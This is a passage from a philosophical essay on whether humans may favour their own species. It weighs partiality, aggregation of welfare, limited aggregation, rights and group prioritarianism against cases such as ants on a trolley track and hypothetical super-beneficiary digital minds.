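Savulescu's most frequent complaint is that species is arbitrary. Species membership depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom, and he doesn't think people have those facts in mind when they say human beings have value. He imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be much bothered, so he concludes that species isn't what matters to us.

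Grau replies that Savulescu is talking about the biologist's concept of "human", and that the concept that matters in ethics is the everyday one, which is much older than genetics and already carries moral meaning. In that everyday sense, our silicon neighbors would still be human. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau reports that she too thinks Williams means more than a biological category.

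The philosopher Cora Diamond illustrates the everyday concept with the fact that we don't eat our dead. A man killed in a car crash can no longer suffer, reason or make plans, so neither his interests nor his abilities explain why we don't eat his body. Diamond thinks a human being is not something to eat, and that it is a mistake to start by asking which property of the corpse forbids it. She isn't trying to excuse cruelty to animals, and Grau notes that she thinks we underrate their moral status. In a related example, Elizabeth Anderson says that a child has a right to learn language but a chimpanzee doesn't, even if it is clever enough to learn.

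McMahan asks whether practices like the taboo on eating the dead should make us doubt the theory that only an individual's own characteristics matter, or whether the theory should make us doubt the practices. The taboo seems hard to give up, but it may have other sources, such as respect for the dead person's wishes and the family's feelings. It is also of little help in deciding whether to relieve a human's pain before a pig's.

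More awkwardly, the everyday concept can expand or shrink. If silicon people are human because they share our lives, then the teacher from Mars, after twenty years in the same school, may have a claim to be human too, and loyalty to humans is no longer loyalty to a species. Many slaveholders, meanwhile, had an everyday idea of "us" that left out the people they enslaved. To correct them, we have to appeal to something besides their use of the word, such as the enslaved people's ability to suffer or the biological fact that they were human.

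In *Humanism* (2018), Kieran Setiya argues that we have a reason to care about human beings that doesn't apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. The reason is that they are human, so it applies fully to people born with severe cognitive disabilities. His argument therefore protects the woman in the burning building better than a theory based on abilities does, and it doesn't depend on a threatened group uniting to defend itself.

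Whether humanism bears on impartial ethics depends on who "we" are. If only humans have a reason to side with humans, a Martian nurse may treat the woman and the chimpanzee alike, and humanism has no implications for how an impartial judge should rank their interests. If Martians have this reason too, being human gives someone's interests more weight from every standpoint, and humanism faces the same problem that a species weight does in the case of the Martian teacher's migraine.

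### Is humanity like a family?

Williams never says that all group loyalties are acceptable, and he mentions the lies and violence that often go with them. So a defender needs a way to tell good loyalties from bad ones.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu borrow an account of partiality from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who wrote about partiality to one's own nation. Hurka thinks it has two bases, a shared history and the good that this history produced. A former SS soldier can't justify favoring an old comrade, because their shared history was evil. A man has no reason to be partial to an exact copy of his wife, because he and the copy have no history together. Most citizens of a country never meet, but together they may have built a national health service. Hurka thinks achievements like that can support some partiality, though less than equally good things that people produce in close contact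 with each other.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu extend this to the human species. Humans share a history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons and produced science, art and a great deal of human welfare. Chimpanzees share some of our biological history, and domesticated animals have taken part in our culture. But only other humans, they say, shared the part in which our distinctive abilities developed.

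That is a weak form of sharing, since nobody alive today took part in most of it. A woman might have lived with her dog for twelve years, with him sleeping beside her bed whenever she was ill, and never have any contact with a certain farmer on another continent. If partiality comes from a shared life, she is much closer to the dog than to the farmer. A shepherd and his sheepdog also do useful work together, and the Martian teacher has colleagues and former pupils. The ordinary grounds for partiality therefore give some nonhumans a claim on particular people that most humans don't have.

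If she can't save both, she should still save the farmer before the dog, and nearly everyone would agree. But the farmer has far more to lose and people depend on him, which are impartial reasons to save him first. The shared history of the species would have to add something to those reasons, and if it is a weaker tie than those between people who know each other, it may not add much.

The history may also not pass Hurka's test. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu say most of us believe humanity has done more good than harm. But humans harm and kill enormous numbers of animals every year. If these animals' suffering counts equally, the belief is open to doubt. If it counts for less because they aren't human, the argument assumes the partiality it was meant to justify.

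People might also need partiality to live well. John Cottingham thinks that a form of partiality is justified if it belongs in most plausible plans for a flourishing human life. He considers "planetism", partiality to creatures from one's own planet, but seems to doubt that we need it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suggest that our lives would mean less if we weren't part of a joint human enterprise. This gives people a reason to want humanity to continue, though the three acknowledge that it may not apply to someone who doesn't expect to benefit.

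The political philosopher G. A. Cohen had a different reason for keeping humanity as it is. He thought we should be biased toward keeping a valuable thing that already exists, even when we could replace it with something better. A college that has always taught only undergraduates may refuse to admit doctoral students, even if they would improve its teaching. We can value a thing for itself, as anyone might value an old cathedral, or for its connection to us, as a musician might cherish the battered instrument she learned to play on, though it has no great value to anyone else. Cohen thought we could value human beings in both ways, flaws included, and he said he wouldn't want to use genetics to eliminate all our bad features.

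Someone who agrees with Cohen can resist Shiller's proposal that we make way for artificial creatures with better lives. But the kind of value the cathedral has isn't a matter of loyalty, because a Martian could recognize it in us and we could recognize it in a coral reef. The kind the instrument has is closer to loyalty. Neither kind of value justifies giving the painkiller to a person before a pig, because that choice doesn't involve replacing the person.

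### What is better and what we may do

Suppose two children a woman doesn't know are drowning on one side of a pier, and her own son is drowning on the other. She can reach only one side in time. From an impartial view, two children dying is worse than one dying. Most people think she may save her son anyway, and many think she must. She can admit to the other parents that the outcome was worse and tell them she saved him because he was her son.

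Human partiality can work the same way. A species weight changes the ranking of outcomes for everyone, while partiality leaves the ranking as it was and changes what a particular agent may do. Suppose a human would lose ten good years by dying and a Martian would lose fifty, and only one can be saved. This is how a species weight of ten for humans compares with a permission to count one's own kind ten times:

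| Who decides | Species weight of 10 | Partiality of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A human | Should save the human | May save the human |
| A Martian | Should save the human | May save the Martian |
| A visitor who is neither | Should save the human | Should save the Martian |

The difference between the two views shows only when someone other than a human decides, which may be why they are so easy to confuse on a planet where humans make all the decisions.

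Given this separation, someone who sides with humans can agree that Sebo's enormous ant population would be better than a small human one and still decline to bring it about. She doesn't need to discount the insects' share of the world's welfare or persuade the alien judge that humans should come first. Nor is she passing off favoritism as impartiality, because she admits to the favoritism and doesn't change the impartial ranking.

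Even if humans may side with humans, a neutral third party need not help us. The visitor in the table has no tie to either side, so it should prevent the larger loss. Some humans have to act as neutral parties too. A judge must not favor her son in court, though she may rescue him first from a river. A donor who gives away her own money is more like the judge at the river, but a foundation that has promised to do as much good as it can has given up that freedom. A government setting rules for farms is harder to place, because it represents its citizens but also decides what may be done to animals that have no say.

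Partiality is also a weak reason for wanting the future to belong to humans. If it depends on a shared history, nobody yet shares one with people who may never be born. Parents can care about their future grandchildren, but they could come to care about artificial descendants as well.

The same permission would let digital minds favor their own kind over humans if they ever controlled most of the world's resources. Humans who had relied on loyalty while they were strongest could hardly object to the principle, only to how far the digital minds took it. Equal consideration would at least give human interests full weight in the digital minds' decisions.

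### How much may loyalty cost others?

In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan says that partiality toward our own species could justify at most doing "marginally more" for its members than for others. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu describe a similar view, in which this partiality is only a tie-breaker, so someone who could rescue either a human or an equally able alien may choose the human.

If the bystander at the trolley lever counts everyone equally, ten million ants outweigh the stranger once each ant would lose the equivalent of more than about two minutes and six seconds of good human life. If she may count the stranger "marginally more", and that means a tenth more, the threshold rises to about two minutes and nineteen seconds. If she may count the stranger ten times, it rises to 21 minutes. But large enough numbers can outweigh any fixed amount of partiality, just as they can outweigh a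 fixed species weight.

Perhaps loyalty isn't a multiplier, since a mother who saves her son probably hasn't worked out how many strangers he is worth. Yet numbers seem to matter even for her. If she could save either her son or a city of a million people, many who defended her on the pier would say she had to save the city, though they might forgive her if she couldn't. It would be surprising if the bond between human strangers could outweigh larger numbers than the bond between a mother and her son.

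Loyalty also permits much more favoritism in helping than in harming. A father may buy medicine for his daughter instead of for a sicker child down the street, but he may not steal the other child's medicine. Loyalty could likewise allow a donor to fund a clinic for people when a charity for hens would do more good, but it doesn't by itself allow a farmer to cage hens so that people can have cheaper eggs. Williams grants that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies toward animals, and Grau, who thinks that being human can matter morally, finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing". People who side with humans and people who follow Singer may not disagree much on what to do about farms.

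Pests are a harder case, because killing them harms them but also protects us. Williams thinks we can have reason to use insecticides without having to claim that it is simply better for us to flourish at the insects' expense. Elsewhere in the essay he quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who said that the tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also in the right to strike it down. A farmer whose crop feeds a village could say the same about locusts. But self-defense among humans has limits, and a man may not kill a crowd of innocent people to prevent a small loss to himself. If insects can suffer, a farmer who sprays a billion of them for a slightly better harvest needs more justification than that his customers are human. He might deny that a billion small harms add up to anything as serious as one large one, but someone with no loyalty to humans could make the same claim about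 aggregation.

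## Can an impartial theory avoid adding up welfare?

An impartial theory might protect the stranger on the track without favoritism by denying that many small harms add up to a large one. Equal concern requires us to give everyone's interests the same weight, but not to add them together.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to combine gains and losses other than adding them up. We can test each one by asking whether it favors a stranger on one branch or ten million ants on the other, and then replacing the ants with a single being that has far more to lose than the stranger. Simple addition favors the ants once each would lose the equivalent of about two minutes and six seconds of good human life, and it always favors the being with more to lose.

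### Good for whom?

In her book *Fellow Creatures*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard claims that "all importance is tethered", meaning that nothing is simply good, because whatever is good must be good for some person or animal. *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (Korsgaard 2025) explains why this rules out addition. Goodness is a relation between a thing and the individual it is good for, so what is good for one person plus what is good for another need not be good for anyone. If goodness were instead a property like redness, we could combine good things to get something better, just as a bouquet of red flowers is a red bouquet.

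In Korsgaard's example, Adam and Bella each get six units of happiness from chocolate. If we give some of Adam's to Bella, who loves chocolate more, he drops to five and she rises to nine, which raises the total from 12 to 14. Korsgaard thinks the change is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and that there is nothing more to say, because there is no combined person, Adam-plus-Bella, who benefits. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she accepts that her view permits only Pareto-optimal changes in the name of the good, so we can't help Bella at Adam's expense on those grounds.

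Bella is a mild super-beneficiary, so the view protects humans well here. However much a digital mind would enjoy Adam's chocolate, its enjoyment is no reason to take the chocolate from him.

The ants are a harder case, because Korsgaard thinks every life has an incomparable value to the person or animal who lives it. She does allow some comparisons, and thinks we should save one person's life before giving chocolates to thousands, because that person has a greater claim on us than any of the others. But on her view a bystander can't justify saving the stranger over any number of ants just by showing that he has more to lose than each of them. She defends the philosopher John Taurek, who would flip a coin between saving one person and saving five others, to give everyone an equal chance. Taurek imagines a man called David who, when told that five deaths are worse than his own, asks whom they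 are worse for.

This reasoning seems to lead to a coin toss between the stranger and the ten million ants, and even between the stranger and a single ant. Few people will accept a coin toss with one ant. Korsgaard could avoid this result by saying that death is worse for the stranger than for the ant, but in *Fellow Creatures* she finds it nearly incoherent to ask whether the human good matters more than the good of other animals. So the stranger gets an even chance at best. He would also get an even chance against a super-beneficiary, which is much better than he would get if we added up welfare.

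The argument against totals is less conclusive than it looks. A class's average height can rise even though there is no "average pupil" who has grown. Likewise, "better overall" could sum up facts about Adam and Bella even if the sum is good for no one.

Korsgaard also objects on moral grounds. In Erich's *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, she says that for utilitarians, people and animals "are just the place where the valuable things happen". Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* that someone who adds up welfare can want each person's well-being separately and for its own sake, without treating people like dollar bills, which matter only for what they add to a pile. This seems right, since a mother can love each of her three children separately and still think it worse to lose two than one.

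### Small claims and large ones

Taurek's view that numbers never count is hard to accept even when only humans are involved, because most people want numbers to count sometimes. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, points out that if we should save one life before preventing one case of paralysis, then on Taurek's view we should also save that life before preventing a billion cases.

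Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments. We ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before we save one person from death. But we ought to save one person from death before we spare any number of people a very minor harm. He explains both with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims:

1. The more an individual stands to lose, the stronger her claim.
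2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Philosophers call this limited aggregation. According to *On Limited Aggregation*, F. M. Kamm defends a similar principle, under which some gains and losses are too small to consider when others have much more at stake.

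Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a hundredth as strong as its strongest competitor. The stranger would lose forty years, so an ant's claim would count only if the ant lost the equivalent of at least 146 days of good human life. Ants almost certainly don't lose that much, so no number of them would outweigh the stranger. But a pig loses 5.15 years on the earlier figures, which is well above the cutoff, and eight pigs together would still outweigh him. *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts* proposes this approach for wildlife management because it considers both the importance of each interest and the number of individuals who have it.

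The rule doesn't mention species, and it can protect an animal from people. The post *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster* suggests that someone might use similar reasoning to defend factory farms, but this would work only if each person gained far more than each animal lost. Suppose a caged hen loses the equivalent of nine days of good human life, and each person who eats her gains a pleasant half hour. Each diner's claim is then less than a four-hundredth as strong as hers, so it doesn't count, and no number of diners could justify caging her.

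The trouble arises when humans have the weaker claims. Lohmar imagines a species with a vastly larger welfare range than ours. Suppose we can either give a billion humans the largest benefit a human can receive or give one member of this species a benefit a million times as large. Helping the humans would do a thousand times as much good in total. But each human claim is only a millionth as strong as the competing claim, so none of them counts, and the single being gets the benefit. Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong and concludes that small size alone can't make a benefit irrelevant. He adds that we have an obvious interest in believing that we have absolute priority over insects, and hardly any in denying such priority to beings that, as far as we know, don't exist.

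A defender could instead measure each loss against the individual's own life. An ant loses everything it has when it dies, so its claim would be relevant to the stranger's, while a headache would remain irrelevant to anyone's death. This version of the rule would also let a billion dying humans count against one dying member of the greater species. But it requires us to add up the ants' claims too, and the ants win again at two minutes and six seconds.

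### Higher goods

Other philosophers limit adding up by the kind of good instead of the size of the claim. On a lexical view, some amount of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one, much as all words beginning with A come before any beginning with B in a dictionary. The higher goods might be John Stuart Mill's higher pleasures or what Parfit called the best things in life. The stranger has friendships, music and plans, while an ant presumably has at most simple pleasures, so on the strongest lexical view his welfare outweighs that of any number of ants.

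This view can also be impartial, since the Martian teacher's friendships count for as much as his pupils' do. But it doesn't protect every human, because a woman with a chimpanzee's abilities may have few of the higher goods. And if some future being enjoys goods as far above friendship as friendship is above an ant's pleasures, that being outranks all of humanity.

The main argument against lexical views is that a long series of small steps connects the higher goods to the lower ones. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, describes a sequence that starts with a million happy humans. Two million chimpanzees, each more than half as happy, have more happiness in total. Four million dogs, each more than half as happy as the chimpanzees, have more still. The sequence ends with barely sentient oysters. If each oyster has a millionth of a human's happiness, more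 than a trillion of them have more total happiness than the original humans.

O'Brien uses the sequence to show where adding up welfare leads, but it also creates a problem for anyone with a lexical view. Suppose that at every step, enough of the simpler animals could make up for any number of the more complex ones. Then enough oysters could make up for any number of humans. Anyone who denies this has to find a step at which some number of the more complex animals is better than any number of the simpler ones. This is hard even between humans and chimpanzees, where it may look easy, because an unbroken line of mothers and daughters runs from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees to every woman alive today. Somewhere along that line, some number of daughters would have to outweigh any number of mothers, although no daughter differed much from her own mother.

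One fairly good reply is that each extra life of the same kind may add less value than the last, so that the total value of such lives approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 for one kind of being and 99 for a slightly simpler kind, then a large enough population of the first kind is better than any population of the second, but no single member of the first kind is better than every population of the second. After enough small steps to simpler kinds, the ceiling could be so low that all possible ants together would be worth less than the first human life.

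But the ceiling applies to humans as well. With eight billion people alive, the value of human lives would already be close to it, so this version protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects the stranger, whose death would hardly lower that value.

Giving extra weight to higher goods could also be bad for almost every non-human species. If only pleasure counts, mice might turn resources into welfare most efficiently, as O'Brien suggests, but extra weight for higher pleasures could make humans the most efficient. The best population would then be nearly all human, with hardly any wild animals.

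### Averages and possible beings

Average utilitarians rank populations by welfare per life. This doesn't change which outcome is better in the trolley case. The same beings will have lived whichever way the trolley goes, so each outcome's total welfare is divided by the same number.

Averaging welfare instead of adding it up matters when we choose whom to create. A small population of happy humans has a higher average than any population of ants, so average utilitarians avoid the rebugnant conclusion. But humans already share the planet with about ten quintillion insects. If a human life contains 100 units of welfare and an insect life 0.0001, the average across humans and insects is barely above 0.0001, and creating a mouse with 0.1 units would raise it. If most insects have bad lives, the average may be below zero. Creating additional miserable insects would then be an improvement, provided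 their lives were slightly less bad than the average.

Frank Hong's *Group prioritarianism* (2024) cites Parfit's objection that, if we judge outcomes by average welfare, whether people should have children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. If animals count too, whether we should breed contented hens could depend on how well Jurassic insects lived.

Hong also shows that few theories rule out replacing humans with super-beneficiaries. He imagines a universe with enough resources for a hundred humans. Someone replaces the humans one at a time, each with ten super-beneficiaries that have a hundred times a human's welfare. Every replacement raises both total and average welfare, and still counts as an improvement if we give extra weight to the worse off. Even a theorist who ignored all welfare above the best human level would have to count ten excellent lives as better than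 one.

Critical-level views don't help much either. On these views, a life adds value only if its welfare is above a certain level, and a life below that level makes the world worse. If we set the level by human standards, ants can't outweigh us, but every contented ant makes the world worse. If we set a separate, lower level for ants, enough of them can outweigh us again. O'Brien reports Williamson's argument that critical-level views face insurmountable problems with animals either way. Super-beneficiaries are above any level that a human could reach.

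Of the existing theories Hong surveys, only strict person-affecting views block the replacement. On these views nobody gains from being created, so creating a vast number of ants wouldn't be an improvement. Hong argues that defenders of these views have to call the populations before and after a replacement incomparable, not equally good, for the same reason that a decent life and a wonderful one can't both be exactly as good as no life.

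A strict view blocks the argument for replacing humans but gives no reason to continue the human species. As Hong notes, if creating happy super-beneficiaries doesn't make the world better, creating happy humans doesn't either. The view also doesn't protect the stranger, because the ants on the track already exist.

Person-affecting views also struggle to explain why a world of happy people is better than a world of different, miserable people. Korsgaard answers that the happy world is better for whoever lives there. This is a sensible way to explain why we should limit climate change. But a world of super-beneficiaries would be better still for whoever lived there, so her solution seems to bring back a reason to create them instead of us.

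### Rights against sacrifice

A surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, even if five deaths are worse than one. Rights of this kind limit what anyone may do to bring about the better outcome, without changing which outcome is better. If the stranger has a right not to be killed, nobody may grind him into medicine for ten million ants, or kill him for the sake of a super-beneficiary, however much it would gain.

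Rights protect humans only from certain acts. A donor who spends her money on insects rather than humans violates no human's rights. In the trolley case, either the stranger or the ants will die, so a right not to be killed favors the stranger only if the ants don't have that right too.

Korsgaard thinks animals have rights. Sebo's *Review of Fellow Creatures* (2019) explains that she sees humans as "active ends", who make the moral law together, and animals as "passive ends", who receive rights under it. Her view gives strong grounds for protecting hens from farmers. The view is harder to accept for insects, because a farmer who plows a field may kill thousands of them and could hardly grow food without doing so.

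Tom Regan defended animal rights on other grounds, but he gave humans priority in emergencies. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he imagines four humans and a dog in a lifeboat that has room for only four of them. He would throw the dog overboard, or even a million dogs, because death would harm each dog less than it would harm any of the humans. By the same reasoning, the stranger would come before any number of ants, if ants had rights at all. The reasoning would also require throwing a million humans overboard to save one being that had much more to lose than any of them.

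Nozick considered a simpler arrangement, which he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people have rights that no total of welfare can override, and animals don't. This protects humans from being sacrificed for ants or super-beneficiaries. Nozick also asked whether beings from another galaxy might rank above us as we usually think we rank above animals. To rule that out, a defender needs a reason why personhood is enough for the strongest rights, so that having greater capacities adds nothing. The ability to give and refuse consent is the best candidate, though some humans lack it.

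### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some people accept adding up welfare but object to letting remote possibilities dominate the total. Sebo mentions that we could answer Pascal's bugging by leaving astronomically low probabilities out of the calculation. If we ignored anything less likely than one in a million, bacteria might be excluded, but ants would still count and could still outweigh the stranger. Super-beneficiaries would be excluded only if they are extremely unlikely to exist or to feel anything.

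So the rule helps only in the strangest cases, and it has several drawbacks. One is that a tiny change in an estimate can completely change the conclusion. Bacteria count for nothing if the chance that they are sentient is slightly below one in a million, but if it is slightly above, they count in full and may be numerous enough for their interests to outweigh everyone else's.

Another problem with ignoring small risks is that they accumulate. Suppose a company's product has a one-in-ten-million chance per batch of poisoning a city. If the company ignores the risk each time, it has about a 63 percent chance of causing the disaster over ten million batches. It could avoid this by considering all the batches together, but then the result depends on how we divide up our decisions. A similar problem arises with beliefs. The chance that ants feel something may be 10 percent, while the chance that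 they feel any exact amount is tiny. Someone who ignored each of these possibilities separately would end up ignoring the ants.

The rule can also make us indifferent to free benefits. Suppose two farming methods cost the same, but one has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing enormous suffering. That chance is an obvious reason to choose that method, but under the rule it doesn't count. We could let ignored possibilities break ties, but then a one-cent difference in price would be enough to make us ignore them again.

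### Hong's group prioritarianism

Hong's own theory is an attempt to show that humanity should not be replaced, even if welfare is all that matters and we should always produce the best consequences. He takes it as fixed that sacrificing humanity to a utility monster would be wrong, and looks for a theory that agrees. His proposal is to give extra weight to worse-off *groups*, where other prioritarians give it to worse-off individuals. With humans and super-beneficiaries as the two groups, the formula is

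$$\text{overall good} = g(W_{\text{humans}}) + g(W_{\text{supers}})$$

where each $W$ is the total welfare of a group. The function $g$ is concave, meaning that each further unit of welfare adds less good the more the group already has.

Suppose super-beneficiaries produce a thousand times as much welfare from the same resources, and $g$ is the square root. If humans get a share $x$ of the resources and super-beneficiaries get $y$, we have to maximize

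$$\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{1000\,y}$$

where the shares add up to 100 percent. The best split gives super-beneficiaries a thousand times our share, which leaves about 0.1 percent for humans. If they are ten thousand times as efficient, we get about 0.01 percent, the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggested. If $g$ is a logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

Hong supports the idea with cases that don't involve digital minds. In one, we can build a mall that gives a thousand humans one unit of welfare a year each, or keep the land as a reserve where a hundred polar bears have five units a year each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would still save the bears. In another, two equally well-off and equally qualified people apply for a job, and one belongs to a historically marginalized group. Many people think hiring that person would do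 more good. These cases suggest that groups matter in some way, but we might instead value polar bears because they are rare, or want to compensate for discrimination because it was unjust.

In the trolley case, suppose the two groups are humans and insects, and their total welfare is proportional to the earlier estimates of eight billion and ten trillion human equivalents. If we take the square root of each group's total, a unit of welfare for a human counts about 35 times as much as a unit for an insect, so the ants outweigh the stranger only if each would lose welfare equal to at least about 74 minutes of good human life. If we take the logarithm instead, each would have to lose about 44 hours. Both methods give the stranger much more relative weight than simple addition does, but enough ants still outweigh him.

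The verdicts of Hong's theory depend on how we divide beings into groups. If everyone is in one group, the theory reduces to simple addition. If each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, which allows replacement. If the theory values each group's welfare by its logarithm, every group gets an equal share. Humans would then get a tenth if they were one group alongside nine recognized kinds of super-beneficiary, but nine tenths if we recognized nine kinds of human and one kind of super-beneficiary. The logarithm also makes it infinitely bad to leave any group with nothing, so if every beetle species were a group, providing for the rarest beetle would come before any finite gain for humanity.

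Hong suggests that a division into groups is relevant if it helps explain large differences in welfare. But in a footnote, he adds that humans and digital minds could be separate groups even if they fared equally well, just as Cantonese speakers in China are a distinct minority. He doesn't offer a full theory of groups, and thinks we should decide which ones count partly by asking which distributions seem right. This risks the same circularity as choosing a species weight to get the right answer, because if we draw the groups so that humanity survives, we can't then use the theory to show that humanity should survive.

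Another problem is that a concave function would make splitting one group into two look like an improvement, even if this were done by slightly oppressing everyone who is bald. To prevent this, Hong holds that populations with different groups are incomparable. He admits that, on this view, oppressing the bald would not make things worse either. But he can still condemn replacement, because the human group already exists. He argues that once super-beneficiaries also exist, a world in which both groups flourish is better than one in which humans have died out.

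The theory is neutral between evaluators, since a super-beneficiary could apply the formula and get the same answer, but it is much less clear that it is impartial between individuals. At the best split, one unit of welfare for a human counts a thousand times as much as one unit for a super-beneficiary. If a human and a super-beneficiary have equally painful headaches, the human's matters a thousand times more because other super-beneficiaries are doing so well, even if this one has a miserable life. Only individuals feel pain, so it is hard to see why a group's total welfare should make a member's pain matter less. Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off individual can take priority over a large benefit to a worse-off one if the better-off individual belongs to a much more disadvantaged group.

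Hong also accepts that the theory can favor the privileged. Suppose there are a few very happy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the population is large enough, its total welfare exceeds the royals', so the royals count as the "worse-off" group. It could then be better to create one more royal with a mediocre life than to double everyone else's welfare. Hong points out that humans are in the royals' position when the other group is insects.

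### Protection from below and above

The table shows how the stranger, or humanity, fares under each rule.

| Rule | Against many small beings | Against a few greater beings |
|---|---|---|
| No totals (Korsgaard) | An even chance | An even chance, and nobody may take from humans just because others gain more |
| Limited aggregation by size of loss | The human wins against any number | One greater being can win against any number of humans |
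| Limited aggregation by share of a life | Enough small beings win | Enough humans win |
| Lexical views | The human wins if he has the higher goods | Humans lose to any being with still higher goods |
| Average welfare | Humans win only in choices about whom to create | Humans lose |
| Strict person-affecting views | No reason to create small beings, but no help against existing ones | The same |
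| Rights | Nobody may sacrifice a human, but humans have no priority in rescue unless small beings lack rights | The same |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Helps only if the small beings are very unlikely to be sentient | Helps only if greater beings are very unlikely to exist or feel |
| Group prioritarianism | Humans count for more, but enough small beings win | Humanity keeps a share |

Humans face a problem whether or not small losses add up, because we have more to lose than ants but less than greater beings. If one large loss can outweigh any number of small ones, whoever has the most to lose takes priority. The stranger is then not sacrificed for the ants, but we are sacrificed for greater beings. If small losses always add up, enough humans can outweigh one greater being, but enough ants can also outweigh us.

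Someone could try to get both kinds of protection by adding a cap to limited aggregation, so that no claim is stronger than a human's claim to life. The ants' claims would still be too weak to count, and a super-beneficiary's claim could at most equal the stranger's. But a cap at exactly the human level is a special clause for humans unless there is an independent reason to set it there.

Rights and group prioritarianism come closest to protecting humans on both sides without such a clause. Rights can forbid others to kill us for the sake of a larger total, but they don't oblige anyone to rescue us first. Group prioritarianism can secure resources for humanity, if humanity is one of the groups that count, but it would let the stranger die for enough ants. None of these rules requires the bystander to save the stranger from both trolleys unless it also includes, in some form, the condition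 that nothing above the human level counts for more.

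## Is it better to accept the conclusion or to reject the theory?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that if certain popular principles about moral standing are true, humans deserve much less priority than they usually get. But in the version of their essay that the journal *Ethics* published in April 2026, one is tempted to accept that humans deserve less priority, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify the principles. In a draft seven months earlier, they had taken no stand.

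More facts about insects probably wouldn't end their disagreement, because it is about whether to trust the principles or the conflicting judgment that the stranger on the track should live.

### Why the verdict might seem wrong even if it were true

Sebo would trust the principles, because he thinks moral theory should improve our moral thinking and not merely confirm it. He blames people's resistance to this verdict on self-interest, speciesism, insensitivity to large numbers and attachment to the status quo.

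Insensitivity to large numbers is easy to demonstrate. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people's concern hardly changes when there are a hundred times as many birds, their confidence about ten million ants probably isn't based on a grasp of how large that number is.

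Attachment to the status quo may also affect our intuitions. Suppose humans had always been a small, comfortable minority who looked after trillions of contented smaller animals. A plan to replace most of those animals with cities and eight billion people might seem as monstrous as the reverse does now.

We can partly check for self-interest by taking humans out of the case. If the trolley threatened either an elephant or ten million ants, most people would probably spare the elephant. Self-interest can't explain that choice, but insensitivity to numbers and a fondness for large animals could.

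Sebo's claim that every moral theory has some implausible implications is especially well supported in population ethics. He cites *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, a 2021 statement in which he and a large group of other specialists agree that a theory can imply the repugnant conclusion and still be adequate.

One of Parfit's arguments helps to explain why an unwelcome conclusion can be hard to reject. Suppose a million people have 100 units of welfare each. If we add another million with 20 units each, whose lives are worth living and who take nothing from anyone, it's hard to see how that makes the world worse. If we then give everyone 61 units, the total rises from 120 million to 122 million and the inequality disappears. Repeating these two steps eventually produces an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Anyone who thinks this outcome is worse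 than the original has to say that adding good lives can make the world worse, that a larger and more equal total can fail to be an improvement, or that a series of changes can make things worse even though no single change does. Many people find each of these claims hard to believe too.

However, the statement is about comparing populations, so someone could fully agree with it and still refuse to send a trolley at a living stranger.

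Past mistakes are another reason to doubt what seems obvious. Many slaveholders thought it obvious that the people they enslaved counted for less. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, American doctors in the 1970s often operated on babies without anesthesia because they doubted that babies felt pain.

But people have also made the opposite mistake. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that humans have often worshipped and obeyed things that didn't deserve it. Some societies killed people as offerings to gods that probably never existed, and presumably found it obvious that the gods mattered more. So history gives us reason to ask whom we have left out, and also to check that the beings we would sacrifice someone for have interests at all.

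### Singer's case against relying on intuitions

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) goes further than Sebo and questions whether a moral theory needs to fit our intuitions at all. He draws on research into moral judgment. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, remembered that the story ruled these out, and often ended up saying they just knew it was wrong.

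Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. In one, a trolley is heading for five people, and most people would pull a switch to send it towards one person. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge, and most people wouldn't. Greene suspected that the thought of pushing someone arouses a strong emotion that the thought of pulling a switch does not. In cases like the footbridge, he found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and the minority who approved of the harm took longer to answer. Singer calls these results preliminary, and *Fresh Air?*, a paper about his argument, says that further research has led to a slight revision.

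Singer attributes the difference to evolution. Our ancestors lived in small groups in which people could hurt each other only at close range, so we have a quick emotional reaction to pushing someone but not to flipping a switch. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether someone is killed in a way that was possible a million years ago. He concludes that there is little point in designing a theory to match judgments inherited this way, as we would under Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium.

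In *Peter Singer on Ethics and Intuitions*, Hauskeller (2015) complains that ethicists, especially broadly utilitarian ones, increasingly present scientific findings as if they refuted common moral convictions. But Singer denies that science can do this alone, and says that linking Greene's data to any moral view takes a moral argument.

Even if Singer is right about the footbridge, his explanation doesn't work for the stranger and the ants, because the bystander pulls a lever instead of pushing someone. By Greene's account, people feel less emotion in this kind of case and try to minimize harm.

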